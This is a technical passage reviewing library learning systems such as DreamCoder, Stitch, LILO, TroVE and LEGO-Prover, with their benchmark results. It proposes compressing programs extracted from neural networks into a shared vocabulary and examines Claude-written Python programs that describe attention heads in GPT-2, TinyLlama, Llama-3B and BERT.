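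### What DreamCoder learned from few primitives

In the most ambitious experiment, Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder 12 primitives like those in the 1959 version of Lisp, an early programming language, and added one operator that lets a program call itself. The primitives included 0, 1, addition, subtraction, a conditional, and operations to build a list and take it apart. DreamCoder solved all 20 of the exercises it was given, which were like those in an introductory programming course.

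DreamCoder's library grew to 11 functions. It first learned "fold", which combines the elements of a list into one result, and then its counterpart "unfold", which builds a list from a starting value. It defined the other recursive functions, including map and the length of a list, in terms of these two. Computer scientists had already identified fold and unfold as the two basic operations on such data, so compression led to a vocabulary that experts had derived from theory. EC², an earlier system with a simpler method of library learning, learned 14 less general functions from the same exercises and could not solve the hardest ones.

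This took about five days on 64 CPUs for 20 exercises, or roughly a year on one CPU. Ellis and colleagues did not use the recognition network here, because so few problems would not have taught it much. They don't generally recommend starting with so few functions, and suggest giving a system broadly useful ones from the beginning.

A second experiment used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from "cheat sheets" for school and medical entrance exams. DreamCoder received numerical examples for each law. Its base language had arithmetic and general list functions such as map and fold, but no vectors. After eight cycles it had learned inner products, vector sums and vector lengths. From these it built a general inverse-square law, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electrostatic force.

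DreamCoder solved 93.3 percent of these tasks in its best run and 84.3 percent on average over five runs. EC² averaged 81.1 percent over three runs, so DreamCoder's more elaborate refactoring made little difference here. The stronger result is that both systems could express most of the laws without built-in vector operations.

Text editing allows a more direct comparison with vocabularies written by people. Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 tasks and tested it on 108 problems from a 2017 program synthesis competition. With ten minutes per problem, it solved 3.7 percent before learning and 79.6 percent afterwards. With the competition's limit of an hour and eight CPUs per problem, it solved 84.3 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for the competition's best program. The competition supplied a different set of hand-picked primitives for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one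 learned library for all of them.

In the list-processing experiment, DreamCoder built new library functions from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then used this to find the largest element, and then the nth largest. With that last function, it could sort a list in five function calls by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. It found this program in under ten minutes. The same program in the base language needs 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

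The DreamCoder paper tests which parts of the system matter by removing either library learning or the recognition network. In writing programs that draw pictures or build towers of blocks, neither reduced version solved more than 60 percent of new problems, while the full system solved nearly all. The paper also tests a version that adds whole solutions to the library instead of shared pieces. Across six domains, no alternative solved more problems than the full system. Training usually took about a day on 20 to 100 CPUs.

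A function that shortens programs is not always one that people would recognize. The drawing library contained polygons and circles, but also curves that Ellis and colleagues admit may be harder to interpret, although the system used them in many drawings. In mechanism extraction, such a function could be a discovery or merely a convenient abbreviation, and we cannot determine which from how well it compresses programs.

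### How Stitch finds the same kind of function faster

DreamCoder's abstraction phase is difficult mostly because it has to handle so many refactorings. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2023) presents a faster alternative called Stitch. Stitch takes a corpus of finished programs and looks for the function that shortens them most. It does not solve tasks itself.

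Stitch builds the function from the outside in, starting from a single hole, written ??, that matches any expression. Consider a corpus with three expressions adapted from the paper:

```
3 + ((2 + 4) * 2)
3 + (4 * (3 + x))
2 * (3 + (x * (2 + 1)))
```

The partial function 3 + ?? matches in four places, once in the first expression, twice in the second and once in the third. If Stitch fills the hole with a multiplication, the result is 3 + (?? × ??), which matches in three places. Turning the remaining holes into arguments completes the function, 3 + (α × β). Each use replaces three nodes with one, so three uses save six nodes. The definition adds five nodes, so the net saving is one node.

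Filling a hole in a partial function can remove matches but never add any, and a function cannot save more nodes at a match than the matching expression contains. The total size of the matching expressions is therefore an upper bound on the savings of every function that could grow from the partial one. Suppose the best function so far saves 17 nodes, and a partial function matches two expressions, with eight and six nodes. No function that grows from it can save more than 14 nodes, so Stitch discards the whole branch without evaluating any of its completed functions.

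Stitch also discards a branch if one of the arguments has the same value at every match, because the value could be part of the body instead. The search still finds the best function, except in a rare case that never changed the result in preliminary tests. Stitch then rewrites the corpus with that function and searches again, so later functions can use earlier ones. Because Stitch optimizes each function in turn rather than the whole set, a different set might compress the corpus better.

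Bowers and colleagues compared the two systems on programs that DreamCoder had written in five of its domains. Stitch needed tens of milliseconds to find a function, which made it 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder, and it used about a hundredth of the memory. Stitch ran on one CPU and DreamCoder on eight. Stitch compressed the programs at least as well as DreamCoder in four domains. In the fifth, list processing, it usually did better but sometimes did worse.

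Bowers and colleagues then used eight larger corpora, each with 250 programs for technical drawings or block towers. Stitch learned up to ten functions from 80 percent of the programs, and they measured how much these functions shortened the other 20 percent.

| Corpus | Average program length (symbols) | Compression of training programs | Compression of new programs | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
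| Nuts and bolts | 76 | 12.0× | 11.6× | 0.2 |
| Gadgets | 143 | 4.0× | 3.9× | 1.8 |
| Furniture | 172 | 5.0× | 4.9× | 2.8 |
| Vehicles | 142 | 4.3× | 4.1× | 1.5 |
| Bridges | 137 | 4.4× | 3.8× | 17.6 |
| Cities | 162 | 3.2× | 3.1× | 50.7 |
| Castles | 189 | 2.6× | 2.6× | 77.3 |
| Houses | 168 | 8.9× | 8.9× | 15.5 |

The libraries worked almost as well on new programs as on the programs they were learned from, so Stitch had found structure shared by programs within each domain. This may be harder in other corpora, because the creators of these ones deliberately built in repeated, hierarchical structure. DreamCoder found no functions in any of the eight corpora, even with hours of computing time and 256 gigabytes of memory.

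Stitch's speed depends on discarding branches early. Without the upper bound, it examined 12 to 208 times as many partial functions. Without any of its shortcuts, it ran out of time or memory on all eight corpora. Stitch also tends to find its best function early in the search, so users can stop it before it finishes.

Stitch is faster partly because it compares programs as they are written. It cannot find the shared doubling in 2 × 8 and 7 × 2 unless something first rewrites 7 × 2 as 2 × 7. It also has trouble with functions like map. In the doubling program, the varying part is first(l) + first(l), and Stitch can't pass this in as an argument because l exists only inside the function.

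Bowers and colleagues partly solved this by running one step of DreamCoder's refactoring before Stitch. They tested whether each system could recover five standard list functions, including fold, unfold and map. A basic version of Stitch found three. With one step of refactoring and DreamCoder's scoring rule, Stitch found all five in 51 minutes. DreamCoder needed four steps of refactoring and more than two and a half days to find all five.

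### A library for programs extracted from networks

DreamCoder learns from tasks, so its library reflects convenient ways to solve them. Its sorting program takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on. The neural network that Huang and colleagues decompiled sorts by looking for the next number above the current one. Both methods sort the list, but a library with a function for the nth largest number would shorten a program that doesn't describe how this network sorts. A vocabulary for extracting algorithms from networks should therefore be learned from programs that describe how networks work.

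A search of recent preprints found no attempt to use DreamCoder, Stitch or a similar system in this way, so the following design is a proposal. Despite its title, *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (2026) applies DreamCoder's compression rule to descriptions of events. Researchers have adapted Stitch to other material. *Twitch* (2026) uses it on the output of an automated theorem prover and notes that Stitch accepts any set of terms. *ReLay* (2026) adapts Stitch's search to code for analog circuit layouts, and *VeriBase* (2026) describes LILO as combining Stitch with a language model.

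The proposal is to extract programs from many networks in one base language, compress them with Stitch, and use the resulting library to describe the next network. The D-RASP programs that Huang and colleagues have already extracted could serve as a first corpus. Each program would first need to be rewritten as a single expression, with every variable replaced by its definition.

The program for copying a string shows what Stitch could find. Its two rounds of attention retrieve the token that followed the current one earlier in the string. In simplified notation, this is

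```
aggregate(select(token,
                 aggregate(select(pos, pos, previous), token),
                 same),
          token)
```

where "previous" and "same" are the library matrices that match the previous position and identical tokens. The expression has 11 nodes. If it occurred in programs from five networks, a library function for it would save 5 × 10 − 11 = 39 nodes. Stitch would then have rediscovered the induction head, a concept that took interpretability researchers considerable work to identify.

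The function would also help with the next network. The expression takes 33 bits when written out with eight equally likely primitives, but just over three as a ninth entry in the vocabulary. A decompiler, which starts from the weights, would produce a shorter and more readable program, with a familiar name in place of several lines.

The raw matrices left in D-RASP programs are a serious obstacle for Stitch. Two networks that separately learned to sort will not have exactly the same matrices, so Stitch would treat them as unrelated. It could still learn the surrounding structure as a function that takes the matrix as an argument.

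Alternatively, researchers could give the same name to matrices that are nearly equal. The rows and columns of a token-with-token matrix correspond to tokens, so matrices from different networks can be compared as long as the networks share an alphabet. If the same matrix turned up in ten networks, that would be a good reason to study it. But Stitch would not reveal that the matrix means "the next larger number", because it can only combine what the base language already contains.

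Researchers would also need to decide which programs count as the same. Treating x + y and y + x as equal does no harm, since both describe a single addition of the same two values. Treating (x + y) + z and x + (y + z) as equal would merge two different mechanisms, because the first computes x + y as an intermediate value and the second computes y + z. Some library learners accept rules of algebra, and for this purpose the rules must leave the intermediate values unchanged. DreamCoder's refactorings are safer because they move parts of a program into and out of functions but do not regroup its additions.

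MIPS makes it possible to use all of DreamCoder, including its search. The lookup tables that MIPS takes from a recurrent network are sets of input-output examples, like DreamCoder's tasks. DreamCoder could learn functions from the tables it solves and use those functions on the harder tables. This would not help with networks for which MIPS produces a faulty table, and the preference for one way of grouping additions would remain a problem.

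A fair test would hold some networks out of the corpus, as Bowers and colleagues did with programs. Researchers could then measure whether the learned library shortens the programs for those networks more than Huang and colleagues' handwritten library does. They would also have to run interchange interventions on the held-out networks, because a library function can shorten a program without matching the network's intermediate values.

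The test could fail because the networks have too little in common. Ellis and colleagues say that a corpus should form a consistent domain, in which functions learned from easy problems help with hard ones. Their example of an unsuitable corpus combines easy list problems with hard graph problems. Functions learned from small networks that sort and copy may be equally unhelpful for a large language model.

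### Mechanisms that occur only once

If a mechanism takes b nodes and occurs once, replacing it with a one-node call saves b − 1 nodes, but defining it adds b. The total grows by one node, whether the mechanism has seven nodes or 700. Compression therefore cannot add it to the library, however important it is to the network's behaviour. The exception is a function whose argument appears several times in its body, which can save nodes even if it is called only once. But DreamCoder removes functions that are useful for only one task, and Bowers and colleagues applied the same rule to Stitch. If each network counts as one task, this rule excludes any mechanism found in a single network, even if that network uses it many times.

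The rule makes sense for its original purpose of avoiding functions that merely memorize a solution. In interpretability, however, researchers may be looking for an unusual mechanism. If someone has tampered with a model so that it misbehaves on a secret input, the mechanism responsible may not exist in any other model. An extracted program could still describe it in full, but only using existing functions.

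How often a mechanism occurs also depends on how researchers divide a network into programs. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) argues that when many sources in the training data share a mechanism, such as squaring a number in both Python and C, training favours networks that store it once and reuse it. Small transformers that could attend to only eight positions at a time behaved this way. In transformers with full attention, the interventions failed at the one location tested, so whether those networks reuse the mechanism elsewhere is unknown. If a network does store squaring once, a program for the whole network may define it once, while separate programs for Python and C would each contain it, so Stitch could find a repetition only in the separate programs.

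A library can even make a unique mechanism harder to find, because every new function adds to the bits per node. Suppose a library learner adds 20 functions to eight primitives, about as many as DreamCoder learned for lists. If all 28 entries are equally likely, each node takes 4.8 bits instead of three. An 11-node mechanism that uses none of the new functions goes from 33 bits to about 53, and the number of candidates grows by a factor of 3.5¹¹, or about 965,000. At a million candidates a second, the search would take more than 250 years instead of two and a half hours. DreamCoder's learned weights could make this worse, since they assign more bits to primitives that earlier solutions rarely used.

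Researchers can avoid most of this extra search time by running two searches in parallel, one with the library and one with only the base language. If each gets half the computing time, finding the unique mechanism takes about five hours, and mechanisms that the library makes easy to find take at most twice as long as they would with the library alone.

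## Language models as library builders, and how often their functions are reused

Compression can only start once a system has solved some tasks, and the resulting functions have no descriptive names. DreamCoder can need days of computing time to solve enough tasks, and Stitch labels its functions with numbers, such as fn_42. Language models can help with both problems. Their training data includes much human-written code, so they can often write a plausible program from a description or suggest a plausible name for a piece of code.

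### Descriptions as a guide to the library

The idea of guiding library learning with language predates the models that now write most programs. Wong, Ellis and colleagues (2021) introduced LAPS (Language for Abstraction and Program Search) in *Leveraging Language to Learn Program Abstractions and Search Heuristics*. LAPS gives DreamCoder a short description of each task, such as "large six gon" for a drawing of a hexagon.

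Compression can favour functions that are too specific, and descriptions can correct this. Suppose DreamCoder has drawn several polygons with sides of length 3. Compression may favour a function that draws polygons with any number of sides, all of length 3, because a second argument for the length would make every call longer. A programmer would want that argument, since the next task may involve small polygons. LAPS estimates how strongly each word in the descriptions is associated with each function in the programs, and prefers libraries whose functions correspond closely to single words. The word "gon" appears with polygons of every size, which favours the more general function.

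LAPS solved 82 percent of new drawing tasks on average, compared with 43 percent for DreamCoder. Its libraries also helped when no descriptions were available. A plain search solved 62 percent of the drawing tasks with LAPS's best library and 41 percent with DreamCoder's best library.

### How LILO builds and names a library

LAPS had to learn how words relate to functions from a few hundred tasks. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead uses large language models, which already associate words with code. LILO repeats a four-step loop.

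First, a language model, OpenAI's Codex, tries to solve the tasks. Its prompt lists the functions in the library, shows some solved tasks with their descriptions and programs, and ends with the description of an unsolved task. Codex writes up to 16 programs per task. LILO runs them and keeps those that reproduce the task's input-output examples, which the prompt doesn't include.

Second, an enumerative search like DreamCoder's looks for further solutions, including ones unlike those in the prompt. Third, Stitch compresses all the solutions into at most ten library functions. It starts again from the base language in every round, so a poor function from an early round can drop out. Fourth, in a step called AutoDoc, another language model names and describes each new function, given its definition and examples of its use.

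Grand and colleagues illustrate the loop with vowels. Several string-editing tasks mention vowels, and the language model solves them by writing "a or e or i or o or u". A search that combined single letters would have to consider 26⁵, or almost 12 million, such expressions. Stitch finds the repeated expression and turns it into fn_42, which AutoDoc names vowel_regex. AutoDoc documents functions one after another, so later descriptions can use this name. For example, a consonant is described as "not vowel_regex".

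The table gives the average percentage of new tasks solved over three runs. The version of DreamCoder used here also had access to descriptions and used Stitch for compression.

| System | String editing | Scene reasoning | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model only | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
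| Language model and unnamed Stitch functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model and named Stitch functions | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (all four steps) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO has the highest average in every domain, but its library adds little in string editing and scene reasoning, where a language model with enumerative search and no library came within half a percentage point. The gap in graphics is 11 points, but LILO's results there had a standard deviation of 22 points across only three runs.

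The library may matter more when descriptions are vague. Grand and colleagues repeated the experiment with descriptions written by crowd workers, one of whom described a drawing of a snowflake as "boomerang". The language model alone fell from 88.7 to 63.1 percent in scene reasoning and from 32.1 to 8.1 percent in graphics, while LILO fell only to 94.8 and 30.0 percent. Enumerative search accounts for nearly all of this difference in scene reasoning, but not in graphics.

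Mechanism extraction would be even harder in this respect, because a component of a neural network comes with no description. Someone would have to write one based on the component's behaviour, and a mistaken description would steer the language model towards the wrong programs.

### When a name helps and when it misleads

The language model solved fewer tasks when given functions labeled only by number than with no library. In string editing, the drop was 23 percentage points. Language models, like human programmers, rely on names to work out what code does, and Grand and colleagues think the numbered labels acted like obfuscated code. Replacing the five vowels in an example with fn_42, for instance, makes the example's purpose less obvious.

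Adding names and descriptions recovered ten of the 23 points lost in string editing and two of the three lost in scene reasoning, but made no difference in graphics. Even with names, the library didn't improve the language model's results in any domain. LILO's lead appears only when enumerative search is added, and this search doesn't use names.

AutoDoc got some names and descriptions wrong. In the string-editing library, it gave the name replace_first_occurrence to a function that replaces the first letter of a word with two other letters, and described it as replacing the first occurrence of a given substring. It also wrote that periods separate the substrings, but in this language a period stands for any letter. In graphics, it named two polygon functions after their loops, without mentioning polygons. It also repeated statements that were true of one function for others where they were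 false. Grand and colleagues suggest that such errors explain why documentation didn't help in graphics.

People extract programs from networks to read them, and most readers will trust a function's name, so a wrong name can mislead them even though it doesn't change what the function computes. For the unexplained matrix in the D-RASP sorting program, AutoDoc might propose the name "next larger number". A researcher could then test this name by replacing the matrix with one that follows the rule exactly and checking whether the program still matches the network.

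### How rarely the functions recur

Solving more tasks doesn't prove that a system has learned a reusable library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) point out in *Library Learning Doesn't* that a strong model can succeed while ignoring a useless library. They instead looked at how often two systems for mathematics reused what they had stored.

LEGO-Prover writes proofs in Isabelle, a language in which a computer can check every step. Its prover attempts theorems with the help of stored lemmas, which are small proven results, and its evolver proves new lemmas and modifies old ones. TroVE answers mathematics questions by writing Python programs. For each question, it generates five programs that don't use its library, five that create a new function and five that import a stored one, then selects the most common answer among the 15.

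Berlot-Attwell and colleagues counted a lemma as reused once if it appeared in two solutions, twice if it appeared in three, and so on. LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them were in the prompt when the prover wrote a successful proof, and only one of these appeared word for word in two proofs. Since the prover might have reworded a lemma, the researchers also searched for lemma names alone. By this measure, six lemmas appeared in two proofs, and none appeared in more.

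TroVE ended up with 15 functions after 3,201 questions. Correct solutions reused only two of them, a test for perfect squares (once) and a test for prime numbers (twice). This count excludes the import statements for standard Python packages that TroVE also stored, because the model could easily have written those without a library.

The original papers had nevertheless reported that both systems outperformed simpler methods, so Berlot-Attwell and colleagues tested both without reuse. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate database for each theorem, so that no lemma could pass from one to another, and it solved one fewer problem. This test covered only 12 problems and two trials, so it could have missed a modest benefit. For TroVE, they replaced the five attempts that import functions with more attempts of the other two kinds. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, significantly in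 two, and fell slightly in geometry.

They proposed self-correction in LEGO-Prover and self-consistency in TroVE as other explanations for the reported gains. LEGO-Prover saves lemmas that failed verification and tries to prove them again. TroVE takes a majority vote among 15 answers, which tends to cancel out occasional mistakes.

### The same budget without a library

*A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) offers a simpler explanation for TroVE's advantage, which is that TroVE made more attempts at each question than the baseline did. TroVE has 15 attempts per question, and the original comparison had apparently allowed the baseline far fewer. When the baseline also had 15, its accuracy rose from the originally reported 12 percent to 24 percent. TroVE reached 22 percent in the paper's reproduction, and 25 percent after the paper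 corrected an error in how TroVE chose the winning answer. The remaining one-point difference was not significant. Self-consistency could not have been TroVE's advantage, since the baseline also takes a majority vote.

Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, reached a similar conclusion about LEGO-Prover. A LEGO-Prover attempt costs about six times as much as an attempt by the baseline, Draft-Sketch-Prove, or 14 times as much with the reasoning model o3-mini, partly because the evolver runs alongside the prover. With GPT-4o mini, 17 LEGO-Prover attempts cost as much as 100 baseline attempts. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

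| Language model | Share of test set used | Baseline | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 10% | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |

LEGO-Prover's apparent gains from its library with GPT-4o and o3-mini disappear once cost is taken into account. Because a library might take time to become useful, the baseline was also run until it had cost about as much as a full LEGO-Prover run. It did about as well as LEGO-Prover when both used GPT-4o, and much better when both used GPT-4o mini. The same comparison was too expensive to run with o3-mini.

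The 2025 study also tested a defence by LEGO-Prover's creators that many lemmas serve as examples to adapt rather than copy. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues measured what share of a lemma's words one would have to delete or replace for the lemma to appear in a proof, ignoring any extra words in between. If eight of a lemma's ten words occur in the proof in the right order, the share is 20 percent. Lemmas in the prover's prompt resembled the resulting proof more closely than other lemmas from the same library did, so the prover was using them. But when the researchers looked for lemmas that resembled two different proofs, the difference disappeared. Each of LEGO-Prover's lemmas helped with only one problem, as a step in its solution, so the lemmas did not form a shared vocabulary.

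### What explicit compression changes

Defenders of library learning can reply that neither TroVE nor LEGO-Prover checks whether a new function is worth keeping before storing it. TroVE stores whatever functions the model writes and occasionally prunes them, and LEGO-Prover stores the lemmas it proves. LILO uses Stitch, which adds only functions that shorten several programs, so every function in LILO's library has more than one use from the start. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues accept much of this. They doubt that language models can reorganize code into a library through prompting alone, and they recommend symbolic methods such as LILO's.

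Grand and colleagues asked GPT-4 to propose functions that would shorten a set of programs, which is what Stitch does. Only 19 percent of its proposals were valid expressions, and those barely shortened the programs, whereas Stitch made them 1.5 to 3.5 times shorter. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer systems also give language models compression as an explicit goal. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (2025) presents Librarian, which groups similar programs, looks up library functions that might apply to them, and has a language model write several candidate versions of the shared code. According to *VeriBase*, DreamProver alternates between proving theorems and merging its lemmas into a library meant to transfer to new theorems.

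A function that recurs in the training programs may not be useful elsewhere. Grand and colleagues therefore froze the libraries and gave each one to the same enumerative search, with no language model and no descriptions. In graphics, the search solved 0.9 percent of new tasks with the base language, 30.6 percent with DreamCoder's library and 41.1 percent with LILO's. In string editing, it solved 22.0, 41.6 and 64.3 percent, respectively. Only the library differed, so its functions must have helped with tasks outside the training set. This comparison is much better evidence of a reusable vocabulary than LILO's overall scores.

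The comparison between LILO and TroVE doesn't prove that compression made the difference, because their tasks differ too. LILO's string-editing tasks were generated from templates, so the same concepts recur. TroVE's questions come from mathematics competitions, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions are too varied to share much beyond what standard Python packages already provide. Running both systems on the same tasks would help separate the effect of compression from the effect of the tasks.

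Recent results also vary with the tasks. *SkillCraft* (2026) tests whether language models can save combinations of tool calls as skills and reuse them. Models invoked their skills 2.3 to 3.0 times on average in easy tasks and 3.0 to 4.9 times in hard ones. On the hard tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 cut their token use by over three quarters. But the benchmark deliberately repeats the same combinations, and does so more often in the harder tasks. *Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) tracked, over several rounds, the tools that language models wrote for perception, geometry and action. Anthropic's Opus reused 35 percent of its tools in later rounds, Sonnet 17 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 9 percent, even though the paper counted modified versions and new tools derived from old ones as reuse.

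A low reuse rate can mean that the tasks had little in common or that the model did not use relevant functions it had stored. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) measures how often tasks give a model the opportunity to reuse a skill. In its task sequences, 69.5 percent of tasks after the first require at least one skill that an earlier task also required. Measuring how often a model actually reuses those skills requires a separate experiment.

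### Held-out reuse as a test for extracted programs

For mechanism extraction, a library should count as a learned vocabulary only if its functions recur in components or networks that played no part in learning it. *Skill-Pro* (2026), which studies agents that store skills, defines a cross-task reuse rate that is easy to adapt. If L is the set of learned functions, the held-out reuse rate is

R = (number of functions in L that appear in at least one held-out program) / (number of functions in L)

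Total program length, the measure proposed for such a test in the discussion of Stitch, can hide how many functions contribute to the saving. Suppose a library has ten functions and shortens the programs for the held-out networks by 30 percent. If one function accounts for the whole saving and the other nine never appear in those programs, R is 0.1. Researchers have then found one shared operation and nine functions that only abbreviate parts of the networks used to build the library.

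The library should not influence the held-out programs before researchers count how often its functions are reused. Otherwise, search bias will favour programs that use those functions. With D-RASP, researchers can decompile the held-out networks without the learned library and then use Stitch to rewrite the programs with it. Unlike a language model, Stitch will not miss a function that fits the code as written.

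Adapted copies should not count as reuse here, although they may be useful to an agent. If a program for copying strings selects the previous position and an edited version selects the next one, the two programs describe different mechanisms. When such variants are common, Stitch can turn the position into an argument of a more general function, and the same test then applies to that function.

How much a high reuse rate proves depends on what researchers hold out. Some of the attention programs that Hayes and colleagues extracted fit several heads, so researchers could learn a library from half the heads of a model and test it on the rest. Success would show that the model repeats certain operations, but other models might not share them. Holding out whole networks is a stricter test if the networks perform different tasks. A function learned from ten sorting networks will probably recur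 in an eleventh, but that would be little evidence of how networks perform other tasks.

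## The case for letting language models write the programs

D-RASP has no primitive for "the next larger number", MIPS cannot represent continuous quantities, and Stitch can only combine what its base language contains. In Python, the next larger number takes one line:

```
min(n for n in numbers if n > current)
```

Python can express any algorithm a computer can run, so nobody has to guess beforehand which operations a network will turn out to use.

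With 100 options per node, a 60-node program takes about 400 bits to specify, and no computer could search through all 2⁴⁰⁰ candidates. Language models make the search feasible because they have learned from human-written code which programs are plausible. If a model has a 1 percent chance of writing the right program on each attempt, 300 attempts will include it 95 percent of the time. Sampling fails if the model would never write the right program, even if Python can express it.

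This approach also extends to much larger networks. MIPS, D-RASP and the Discrete Transformer produced programs for small networks trained on artificial tasks. Hayes and colleagues obtained programs for every attention head in four language models trained on ordinary text, the largest with about three billion parameters.

### From logical formulas to Python

An earlier method for describing parts of ordinary networks used a much smaller language. In 2020, Mu and Andreas introduced compositional explanations of neurons, which are logical formulas that should be true exactly when a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold. For networks that process text, the formulas combine statements such as "this word is present" with "and", "or" and "not", according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021). Some also refer to parts of speech, or to words that two sentences share.

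Mu and Andreas scored each formula by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of inputs on which the formula is true and the neuron is active, divided by the number on which at least one of these holds. If a neuron is active on 10 sentences and a formula is true of 12, with 8 in common, the IoU is 8/14, or 0.57.

Even this small language is too large to search completely. With c concepts, o ways to connect them and at most n concepts per formula, the number of formulas is

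Σₖ oᵏ⁻¹ · c(c − 1)…(c − k + 1), for k from 1 to n

as La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, calculate. For 1,000 concepts, three connectives and up to three concepts per formula, this gives nine billion. In image networks, each formula also has to be compared with the neuron pixel by pixel across a whole dataset.

Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps the best few formulas of each length and extends only those. If it kept ten formulas per round, it would check about 61,000 instead of nine billion, but it can miss the best one. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 pixels, all showing white cats, and the concepts "white" and "cat" each cover 1,000 pixels. Each concept alone has an IoU of 0.1. If ten other concepts score 0.2, the search drops both and never tries "white and cat", which might fit perfectly.

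The method in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) guarantees the best formula inside the beam, but the best formula overall may already have dropped out. La Rosa and Gilpin found an algorithm that guarantees the best formula overall. Like Stitch, it estimates how good any extension of a partial formula could be and discards branches that cannot lead to the best one. They found that 10 to 40 percent of the explanations from beam search were suboptimal when concepts overlapped.

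Nobody can offer such a guarantee for Python programs written by a language model. But the guarantee covers only formulas built from the listed concepts. If the neuron responds to something that isn't on the list, the best formula may still be a poor description.

### How a language model writes a program for an attention head

In June 2026, Andreas returned to the problem with Hayes and Li, describing attention heads with Python programs instead of neurons with logical formulas. Each program takes a sentence as text and predicts one head's attention matrix.

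Hayes and colleagues first ran each model on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and recorded the attention matrices of every head. To fit the matrices into a prompt, they kept only the largest 2.5 percent of the attention weights and listed them as pairs of tokens. When a head in GPT-2's first layer processes the sentence "'He followed me everywhere!' Lily said with a smile", "He" attends to itself with weight 1.000 and "with" attends to itself with weight 0.988. Most of the other large weights also connect a token to itself, so a short program could describe most of what this head attends to.

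The prompt, about 4,000 tokens long, contains this summary, some hints about patterns to look for and a list of helper functions, including tools for analysing grammar. The language model must write a Python function that works on new sentences. Each row of the predicted matrix must sum to one and, for models that generate text, no token may attend to a later one.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the programs. Hayes and colleagues ran each one and scored it zero if it failed to run. They then showed Claude the sentences where its program had done best and worst, with the real and predicted attention, and asked for a revision. After this single round of feedback, they kept whichever version fitted held-out sentences better.

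Their score extends IoU from true-or-false values to attention weights. If A is the real attention matrix and Â the predicted one, then

IoU(A, Â) = Σ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

where both sums run over all pairs of tokens. Take a sentence of two tokens. The first can attend only to itself. The second gives 80 percent of its attention to the first token, but the program predicts 50 percent.

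| Attention | Head | Program | Smaller value | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 to token 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| From token 1 to token 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 to token 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| From token 2 to token 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |

The IoU is 1.7/2.3, or 0.74. Because every row sums to one, the score depends only on the share s of the attention that the program places correctly:

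IoU = s / (2 − s)

In the example, s is 1.7/2, or 85 percent. An IoU of 0.7 means that the program places 82 percent of the attention correctly.

In the last step, Hayes and colleagues scored all of a model's programs against each of its heads and assigned each head the best-fitting program. The final collection has 1,664 programs, one written for each head in the four models, chosen from fewer than 4,000 candidates. The language model cost about $150 in total, or nine cents per head, so a researcher could afford ten times as many attempts.

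### How closely the programs fit

The programs did better than three simple baselines: attending to a random token, always attending to the same randomly chosen token, and spreading attention evenly. The size of the improvement is less clear because the main text and the appendix give different averages.

| Model | Heads | Mean IoU of the program written for the head (appendix) | Mean IoU of the best program (appendix) | Mean IoU of the best program (main text) |
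|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 704 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3B | 672 | Not measured | Not given | 0.79 |

The main text also states that choosing the best program raised the mean by 0.15 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in TinyLlama. These differences match the appendix, so the lower figures are probably safer. Hayes and colleagues also changed the abstract, which claimed an average above 75 percent in June 2026 and now claims a median "as high as 70%".

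Llama-3B's score is the most doubtful. In the main text, Hayes and colleagues say its heads are the easiest to describe, and they attribute this to heads becoming more specialized in larger models. But in the appendix, they describe its scores as generally moderate and contrast them with GPT-2's "high-confidence matches".

The fourth model, BERT, had the worst fit. Its tokens can attend in both directions, so more attention patterns are possible. One program for BERT predicted that tokens attend to themselves, but the head showed no such pattern. In every model, some heads remain poorly described, and Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial fraction have an IoU below 0.6.

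The best program for a head was usually one that Claude had written for a different head. This was true of 95.8 percent of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9 percent in TinyLlama, which leaves six heads in GPT-2 and one in TinyLlama whose best program was the one written for them. If it made no difference which head a program was written for, chance would produce one such head per model on average, which matches the result for TinyLlama.

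A program that wasn't the best match for its own head could still have been a close second, so Claude may have learned something from the summaries. But a mean IoU of 0.28 implies that the programs written for TinyLlama's heads placed, on average, at most 44 percent of those heads' attention correctly. Most of the improvement came from having hundreds of other programs to choose from. Claude seems to have contributed mainly a variety of plausible programs, which the scoring then matched to heads.

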